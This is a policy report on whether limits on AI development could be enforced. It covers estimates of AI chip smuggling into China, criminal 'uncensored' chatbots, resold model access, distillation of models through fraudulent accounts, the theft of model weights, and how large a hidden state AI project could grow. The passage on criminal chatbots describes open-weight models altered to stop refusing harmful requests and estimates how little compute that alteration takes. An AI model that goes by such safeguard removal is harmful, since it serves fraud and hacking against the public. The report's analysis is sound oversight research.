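Advanced chips, like nuclear materials, are expensive and specialised, which is one reason Scher and colleagues consider limits on training verifiable. Chip production is in some ways easier to control than nuclear technology, because no ordinary engineering firm could make an advanced AI chip, whereas Khan had centrifuge parts made at a factory in Malaysia.

The comparison with biology is more convincing once the chips are in use. Undeclared weapons-grade uranium is incriminating wherever an inspector finds it, but a building full of AI chips may be serving customers of a bank or a video site. A developer could therefore have a cover story as plausible as a pesticide factory would be for a weapons program.

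Software is harder to contain than either kind of weapon. Someone who received a copy of Khan's bomb design still needed enriched uranium, which takes years and a large plant to produce. A copied AI model is ready to run, and seizing the original cluster would not recover the copies.

Baker is fairly optimistic about inspecting large AI sites. He argues that, with enough preparation, the difficulties would be no worse than those governments managed in nuclear arms control. This preparation would include ways to check chips without revealing a company's secrets, and a limited inspection system that governments could expand later. His argument covers training on thousands of specialised chips, so it offers less reassurance about small clusters. It also relies on a history in which governments had time to learn from mistakes. Nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret work but got a second chance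 because Iraq had not finished a weapon.

AI may also change how well past detection rates predict future ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates a contest between technologies that help countries hide nuclear work and those that help others find it. AI could replace some of the skilled people a secret programme needs, which would leave fewer potential defectors. It could also help analysts search satellite images and trade records. The simulated outcomes become more uncertain as AI advances, and there is no obvious reason why detection should always benefit more than concealment.

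AI differs from the older programmes most in speed. Even the quickest detections in the table took about two years, but a large covert cluster could exceed the highest proposed training limit in less than a year.

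## How large is the illegal trade in AI chips?

Smuggling is already one illegal source of the chips that a secret AI project would need. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have delivered large numbers there anyway. Nobody knows exactly how many, but there is more evidence about this trade, from court papers, news investigations and statistical models, than about any other part of a hidden AI sector.

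### What the export controls forbid

The 2022 rules require exporters to get a licence from the US Commerce Department before sending advanced chips to China. The department tightened and extended the rules in October 2023. Nvidia made a weaker chip for Chinese customers, the H20, which complied with the rules until the government restricted it for a few months in 2025. Since December 2025 the government has allowed sales of the more powerful H200 under licence, but it still bars sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November 2026.

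Exporting controlled chips to China without a licence is a crime, but selling them inside China breaks no Chinese law. The trade is therefore a grey market, in which a broker in Singapore may face prison while a shop in Shenzhen advertises the same chips online.

Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in foreign data centres. Grunewald explains that this is generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. He thinks smuggled and remotely rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The smuggling estimates below exclude rented chips.

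### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI computing. Its analysts first listed public allegations from 2024 and 2025, taken from indictments and news investigations, and left out attempts known to have failed. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips with the combined capacity of 282,000 H100s, because many were Blackwells, which each have about two and a half times the capacity of an H100. Two cases, involving the companies Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost nine-tenths of the capacity.

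Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the reports are about 80 percent accurate and uses separate ranges for the big cases. Its range for diverted Supermicro servers is $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, and its range for Megaspeed includes the possibility that the company diverted nothing.

Epoch AI then has to correct for undiscovered smuggling. It assumes that journalists and authorities have found about 25 percent of the smuggled compute, and gives a 90 percent chance that the true rate is between 10 and 80 percent, although a note in the same study gives the upper end as 60 percent. The 25 percent is a judgement by analogy, influenced by estimates that authorities detect about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects a higher detection rate than for some other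 illegal trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often uncover earlier shipments too.

These steps give a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. A quarter of 530,000 is about 130,000, so the discounts for weak evidence remove roughly half of the original 282,000. The table divides both 130,000 and 282,000 by different detection rates. This is simpler than Epoch AI's model, which repeatedly draws random values for every uncertain input.

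| Share of smuggling detected | Total if all 282,000 reached China | Total if 130,000 did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 520,000 |
| 50% | 560,000 | 260,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 160,000 |

The estimated total varies by a factor of about two depending on how many of the allegations are accepted, and by a factor of eight across the plausible range of detection rates. Further trials could settle whether particular shipments reached China, but they would reveal much less about how many shipments remain unknown.

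Epoch AI made a separate estimate by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops a month later. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that there were 38 to 150 sellers and that each sold about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that these sellers handle about 82 percent of the trade, since some buyers arrange their own imports. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips a year, which implies a total trade of about 146,000.

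The reseller method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 and an even wider interval, from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI averaged the simulated results of both methods, with more weight on the diversion estimate, and got a median of 660,000 and a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is closer to the reseller figure, despite that method's lower weight, because both methods occasionally produce very large values that pull the averages up. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is reasonable if the two methods have different errors. But they share several cases, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

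At the median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's at the end of 2025. That is roughly as much compute as xAI, a leading American laboratory, had at the time. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories. Smuggling would therefore account for about a fifth of the country's compute at the low end of the interval and more than half at the high end.

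Epoch AI says the real total almost certainly exceeds 300,000. That is slightly stronger than its model supports, since the model gives a 5 percent chance of a total below 290,000.

### Do other estimates agree?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an earlier estimate for 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended it to 2025. The ranges in Epoch AI's comparison are 90 percent intervals.

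| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100-equivalents, total | | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

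The estimates agree more closely on the number of chips than on their capacity. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. It estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, while their total capacity tripled. Smugglers benefit from better hardware, as China's hidden bitcoin miners did.

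This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers and their volumes largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, the other estimates would be wrong too, though Epoch AI's would be somewhat less affected because it also uses a list of diversion cases.

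CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) also reports 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but CNAS warns that the data are patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can advertise chips they do not have, or the same chips as another seller.

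Customs records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, also for Epoch AI, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the average value of the servers in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. A gap this large from one country is consistent with a smuggled total in the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, although trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling and not every server contains AI chips.

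Newer allegations could raise the estimates. Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS study, cites a report in The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, worth at least $7.5 billion. That is more chips than in all the known cases on Epoch AI's list combined. The claim comes from two people who know the former executive, and nobody has established how many of these chips belong to cases already counted.

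### The Supermicro case

The largest prosecution involves Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as a front for customers in China, and that at least $510 million worth reached China in a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone.

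The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the front company bought. Prosecutors allege that most of it went to China, but have not claimed that all of it did. They also allege that the company could not have stored or used so many servers. Grunewald cites reporting that identifies the company as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

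Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, Freifeld (2026) reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw denies the charges, Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. On 8 December prosecutors replaced the original indictment with a broader one that adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) describes Liaw as awaiting trial, Chang as at large and Shao as a fugitive. The most serious charge in the March indictment carries up to 20 years in prison, but that is little threat to a defendant whom the American authorities can't arrest.

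### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that rented Nvidia servers to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Between 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion or more. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it located about 86,000 of them. Epoch AI counted the other 50,000 as allegedly diverted.

Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one". If he is right, Epoch AI's total for known cases falls from 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 171,000. But according to Grunewald, two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

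American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department cited a significant risk of diversion but did not declare that any had occurred.

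In the December indictment, prosecutors go further and allege that Shao paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. Oreskovic (2026) notes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that this appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked the company to chip smuggling. The indictment charges three individuals but not Megaspeed. The company denies smuggling and says that it did "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Investigations in Singapore and the United States were still under way in late November, as Liang (2026) reported in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

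The new indictment also means Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice. In April its analysts treated the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases as separate because Megaspeed appeared to have other suppliers. If some of the Supermicro servers were meant for Megaspeed's customers, the cases are at least related, and any overlap would lower the total.

### Operation Gatekeeper and the smaller cases

Operation Gatekeeper is much smaller but has produced firmer evidence. The Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, were in custody on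 related charges when prosecutors announced the case in December 2025.

$160 million would buy more than 5,000 chips at about $30,000 each. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips that the plea agreement indicates reached China. The authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash.

At the server prices in the Supermicro case, 660,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $12 billion, so the $50 million seizure, though large for one case, was less than half a percent of the total. Epoch AI's 25 percent is the share of smuggling that somebody eventually discovered, often after the chips had arrived. The seizure rate in the break-even formula is a different figure and seems to be far lower.

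The chief executive of Aperia, a Singapore cloud company, has pleaded not guilty to charges over the alleged smuggling of chips that Epoch AI estimates at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* announced a case against three people accused of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips to ship to China through Thailand.

### Large suppliers and small shops

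C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for restricted AI chips. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

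Those shipments averaged about $270,000 each, roughly the price of nine H100s at the prices above. The purchases and shipments together come to $15 million, well under 1 percent of the total in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips the documents explicitly mention.

The known trade therefore has a few very large suppliers and many small sellers. It may be less concentrated than it appears, because a firm that buys billions of dollars of servers attracts more attention than one that buys a dozen. But if the concentration is real, it makes enforcement easier, because breaking up the two largest alleged operations would have removed most of the known supply, while arresting two small sellers would hardly have affected it. Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption of several major operations may reduce the flow, though it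 makes no firm forecast.

Under a strict ban, even one medium-sized order could supply enough chips for a prohibited training run. A seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. With that many H100s, a developer could exceed the lowest proposed training limit, 10^24 FLOP, in three to five months. The Information reported one order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese electrical-appliance company, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in about four months.

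### What buyers pay

Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. The mark-up varies between deals. In one, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a mark-up of 28 percent. The electrical-appliance company paid $120 million for its order, or $50,000 per chip.

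These mark-ups cover the brokers' profits, transport and losses as well as the risk premium, so they don't measure how much smugglers fear punishment. CNAS calculates that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made about $140 million between them.

Even a mark-up of 100 percent is far smaller than the one on cocaine, and not every Chinese user faced high prices. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Smuggling may have contributed by adding to supply, but local demand and running costs also affect rents.

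### Have smuggled chips trained leading Chinese models?

Leading Chinese developers use Nvidia hardware. CNAS examined 22 notable models that were developed exclusively in China and had public information about their hardware. Only two were trained on Chinese chips. It is unclear how many of the other 20 involved smuggling, since developers could have used chips bought before the controls, weaker chips imported legally, or servers rented abroad.

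The evidence is stronger for Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models. Grunewald cites a Bloomberg report on Chinese financing documents, according to which Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. A drone distributor owns the servers and got them from an arm of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the filings. Even if they are accurate, they do not prove that Moonshot trained a particular model on the servers, because it could be using them for inference.

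In November 2026, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reported that researchers had found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such a trace could show what hardware a developer used, but not where it was. A Chinese company could have rented the same chips lawfully in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* gives a more specific location, but a telecommunications network may carry many customers' work.

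Smuggled chips make up so much of China's compute that they have likely contributed to some Chinese models, but nobody has publicly proved that a leading model depended on them. China has more than a million legal H100-equivalents, so a developer without smuggled chips might have trained the same model later, or used rented chips and served fewer customers.

### Nvidia's changing position

In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the US Senate that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes the two statements together.

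Huang says he believes that Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them on to China. He told senators that no company can stop smuggling alone, and he blamed leaks among the customers of Nvidia's customers. In the same written statement, he listed new compliance measures, including a board committee and wider use of software meant to combat smuggling (Hanson, 2026, *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*). Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Huang of taking part in the Supermicro scheme.

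Nvidia has also called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware. That is fair globally, since smuggled chips make up 3 percent of the world's compute, but it is a poor description of their share of China's compute, which is a third.

### If the buyers' government also banned the chips

The Chinese government does not punish people for selling these chips, which makes the trade much easier than illegal AI development would be under a worldwide ban. Sellers can advertise to strangers, universities can record their purchases in official documents, and a company can use a smuggled server in an ordinary data centre. If China joined a ban and enforced it, those advertisements, records and servers would be evidence of a crime. Many businesses would probably stop buying. Researchers would find it harder to estimate the size of the remaining trade, because sellers would no longer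 advertise.

China's treatment of legal imports suggests how much a government's attitude matters. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. That is almost as much capacity as Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. Several big internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 H200s each. Such prominent firms have too much to lose by defying their government, so the example is a better guide to licensed companies than to criminals.

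A wider ban could also make smuggling more tempting for the remaining buyers. Chinese developers can currently rent chips abroad or use domestic ones, and they don't have to hide what they train. If a treaty removed those options, some developers might pay far more than double for smuggled hardware.

Today's trade is most informative about state projects. Prosecutors allege that some customers in the Supermicro case had ties to the Chinese military. If a government signed a ban and secretly kept training AI, it could protect its brokers at home much as Chinese law protects chip sellers now. The hundreds of thousands of chips that have already reached China would then be a realistic guide to what those brokers could supply.

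## What AI models are already built or used without permission?

Anyone who only wants to use a powerful model doesn't need smuggled chips, because a legal developer has already paid for the training. Criminals sell chatbots without safeguards, and unofficial resellers offer American models in countries where the developers refuse to do business. American laboratories also accuse Chinese ones of using fraudulent accounts to copy their models. Most of this activity is use rather than development, and the development is done mainly by large companies that operate openly.

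### Criminal chatbots

Since 2023, sellers on underground forums have advertised chatbots for writing phishing emails and malware. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) gives WormGPT and FraudGPT as examples. FraudGPT's seller asked $200 a month in 2023, ten times the price of an ordinary ChatGPT subscription.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) has the best count of "uncensored" models, most of which are open-weight models altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. The researchers found 188 web applications, with 543 models behind them, in seven public directories of AI tools. Most of the applications offered uncensored chat and some offered erotic role-play, so 188 is not a count of criminal services. The researchers found only 32 relevant listings on three underground forums. Forum users wanted help with hacking and malicious code, but they also shared free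 instructions for replacing the paid products, which probably limits what sellers can charge.

Altering a model in this way is development only in a weak sense, since it removes refusals and adds little ability. It also takes very little compute. Training needs roughly six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Adjusting a model of 70 billion weights on 100 million tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10^19 operations (FLOP), or less than two hours on 16 H100s. The lowest threshold in the proposals described earlier is 10^22 FLOP, so none of them would apply to it.

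Some of the most capable criminals use ordinary commercial models instead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected members of an extortion group who carried out attacks for about three weeks with AI access stolen from a victim. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, and at least 25,000 people talked to these profiles in two weeks of April 2026. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it can observe only its own models, so the cases don't show what share of criminals prefer altered open models. With either kind of model, the quality of the criminal's tool depends on what a legal developer has built.

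### Resold access

OpenAI does not offer direct access to its models in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic has similar restrictions. Resellers sell access anyway, often at a discount. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, measured how widely scientists use these resellers. They began with 2,113 papers with published code from two AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that called a commercial model, 21 used an unofficial reseller. By tracing those resellers through other projects, the researchers found 17 services and 187 papers that had used them.

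Customers often did not get the model they had paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model connections sold by three of the services. Eleven failed a test of whether the model was the one advertised, and another three gave answers suspiciously different from the official ones. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 percent through the official service and about 37 percent through the resellers. The identity test is probabilistic, so a failure is strong evidence of a swap but not proof. The other 14 services may be better or worse.

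In April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on competition with China, reported that one wholesaler in this trade supplied more than 70 smaller resellers and handled over $1 million of usage a day. At that rate, it would handle about $365 million a year. That figure covers only one business, but it is small compared with chip smuggling, which is worth billions of dollars a year.

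Bans on individual resellers have had limited effect. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts of a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, but the operator was back within days. Four of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found have shut down, but a new one needs little equipment because the models run in the developer's data centre.

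### Unregistered services in China

China's 2023 rules require public AI services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Many small services ignore such requirements. Only one of the 17 resellers had even the ordinary filing that China requires of websites, and 15 were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves.

In June 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, said the first stage of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products. That total combines missing registrations with other offences, such as harmful content, so it is unclear how many of the products were unregistered. The share of offending products that the campaign detected is also unknown.

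An unregistered chatbot may run on a legal model, because the offence is offering the chatbot to the public without registering it. The regulator can find such services fairly easily because they have to attract users. A company that trained a forbidden model for its own use would not appear in any app store, so we can infer very little from the 3,500 cases about how often the authorities would catch it.

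### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of service.

The number of alleged cases grew quickly in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of conducting 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, a letter seen by Reuters attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories. It gave the following counts for five of them. The daily averages are calculated from its totals.

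| Company | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May–July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The counts cover different periods, so DeepSeek's total is lower than Moonshot's even though its daily rate was much higher. Alibaba's count overlaps with the one in the June letter. Anthropic alleges that some exchanges began as questions from Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers, which the companies secretly passed to Claude. They allegedly displayed Claude's answers as their own models' work and kept some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic also says that SenseTime, another of the seven, bought records of other people's conversations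 with Claude, which means resale can supply material for development.

The US government supports the accusations. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the agencies consider distillation a critical part of China's industrial policy on AI. Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale copying, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

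The companies have said little. None of the three laboratories accused in February had replied when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. China's Ministry of Commerce called the September allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. In an earlier statement, the ministry denied any distillation from American models while arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries, according to the introduction to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

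Independent researchers have questioned at least one of the accusations. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that several experts pointed to a lack of evidence for American officials' claim that Moonshot had built the model this way, and that some credited the company's technical innovations. Anthropic's counts are much more specific, but they come from a competitor's private records and measure how much the companies collected, not how much their models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about China's AI sector as a whole.

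It is also unclear whether distillation breaks American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage, according to *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a US government commission (Lohn, 2026). Using stolen credit cards to open the accounts is a crime, but training a model on the answers may be only a breach of contract, in which case it would not be unsanctioned development in the strict sense.

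Of the activities in this section, distillation comes closest to development because it produces a better model. The extra training takes little compute. If each of Alibaba's alleged exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, and the company used them all to train a model with 30 billion weights active for each token, the run would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is just over 1 percent of what Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1. In theory, 16 H100s could finish it in a little over three months. The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would require approval for a run of that size, but a rule that began at 10^25 FLOP would not cover it.

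A small criminal group with the same chips could not get the same result, though, because it would also need a strong model to start from and people who know how to train it. The accused companies already had both. Distillation also depends on continued access to the original model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that copied abilities may not last as detection improves. Some defences seem to work. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to models with weaker safeguards, including one from another American laboratory.

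### Could someone steal the weights?

A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would skip the training run but would still need hardware to run the model and skilled staff to improve it.

Lohn thinks China's motives for stealing AI were limited until recently but are growing, particularly because the best models now help with hacking. He notes that many AI companies are young and have little experience as targets of sophisticated spies. In testimony to Congress the same month, Yusuf Mahmood said he expected theft to escalate and warned that it could eventually involve substantial help from China's security services. Neither estimates the probability of a successful theft.

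Neither Lohn's testimony nor the House committee's report cites a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights. The committee's report describes the first American conviction for AI-related economic espionage. In January 2026, a jury found that a former Google engineer had stolen more than 1,000 files about the company's AI supercomputers. Those files could help someone build a training cluster but would not provide a finished model.

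Models less advanced than the best of their day have leaked. In March 2023 Meta's first Llama model appeared online about a week after the company offered it to approved researchers. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of Mistral's models. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's computers.

Keeping a model private makes distillation harder but theft more attractive. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Lohn argues that China would have to steal Mythos to find out what it can do. A ban that left powerful unreleased models on company servers would also make theft attractive, so it would need to require strict security for those models.

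### If legal development stopped

Today's private underground improves largely by waiting for legal developers to release better models. Criminals can alter the open-weight ones, and resellers can sell access to the commercial ones. A ban on frontier training would end these upgrades, but people would keep what they already have.

They already have fairly powerful models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Fortune (2026) called it the largest open-weight model ever. Moonshot said it performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5. An analyst quoted in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026) said that running it well requires racks of Nvidia hardware that cost $4 million to $6 million each. A standard rack of that kind holds 72 Blackwell chips, or about 180 H100-equivalents, 11 times the largest private cluster that Scher and colleagues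 would allow. Enforcing that limit could therefore prevent small groups from making full use of the best open model, though they could still run smaller ones.

Resale and distillation could both continue for as long as companies were allowed to serve their existing models. Lohn puts Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders, and copying could close part of that gap even if every American laboratory obeyed the ban. Shutting down public access would prevent new copying, but the companies doing it would still have the exchanges they had saved.

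After that, anyone who wanted a better model would have to develop it themselves. Some private groups would try, helped by the falling cost of training, but most have only ever modified other people's models. Many would probably keep using the models they had, at least while those were good enough for fraud or hacking.

Even China's military relies heavily on commercial developers. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick examined thousands of the military's procurement documents and found requests for systems built on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and others. In May 2025, one military laboratory asked for 16 H100s for research using two such models. As far as the researchers know, China's most capable AI is built by commercial laboratories, not the government. If those laboratories had to stop, a government that wanted to continue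 in secret could take over their staff, chips and saved data, which no criminal group could do.

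## How large could a hidden AI project become?

A government that took over a laboratory's staff and saved data would still need chips that foreign inspectors didn't know about. Several groups' estimates of how many it could keep range from 10,000 H100-equivalents to almost 3 million. All involve a good deal of guesswork, because nobody has yet tried to inspect the world's AI chips. A hidden project's progress would also depend on whether it could use methods that others discovered, which may matter as much as the number of chips.

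### The agreement in *AI 2040: Plan A*

The most detailed estimate comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes, year by year, how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo presents the scenario as a proposal rather than a prediction.

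*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains how the agreement would work. The two governments take joint control of new chip production, locate the existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Most chips are in sites too big to hide, and many of the others can be traced through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Companies may keep training new models in the inspected data centres, up to a limit on capability that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and use those models to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

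Alexander writes that inspectors would find about 98.5 percent of the chips. The plan makes the worst-case assumption that a government is using the other 1.5 percent to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The team calculates that such a project would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage by setting off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The lawful side has to finish its safety work before then, so the size of the hidden project helps set the agreement's timetable.

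### How many chips could a state keep?

The scenario's supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips that begins one year before the deal, while the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. Its estimate, quoted in a list of open research questions about AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, is that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, with 80 percent confidence, without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Alexander's 1.5 percent is slightly above the top of that range, so it corresponds to an unusually successful effort.

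The condition about evidence matters because American agencies might strongly suspect a hidden project and still be unable to prove it, as happened for years with the Soviet biological weapons programme. The team's median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents doesn't account for inspectors finding some of the chips later. One team member thinks the United States could hide a similar share, though the team has studied that case less closely.

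In one branch of the story, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. If the world had 200 million when the deal began, the supplement's full range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. Members of the AI Futures Project had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and say they remain very uncertain.

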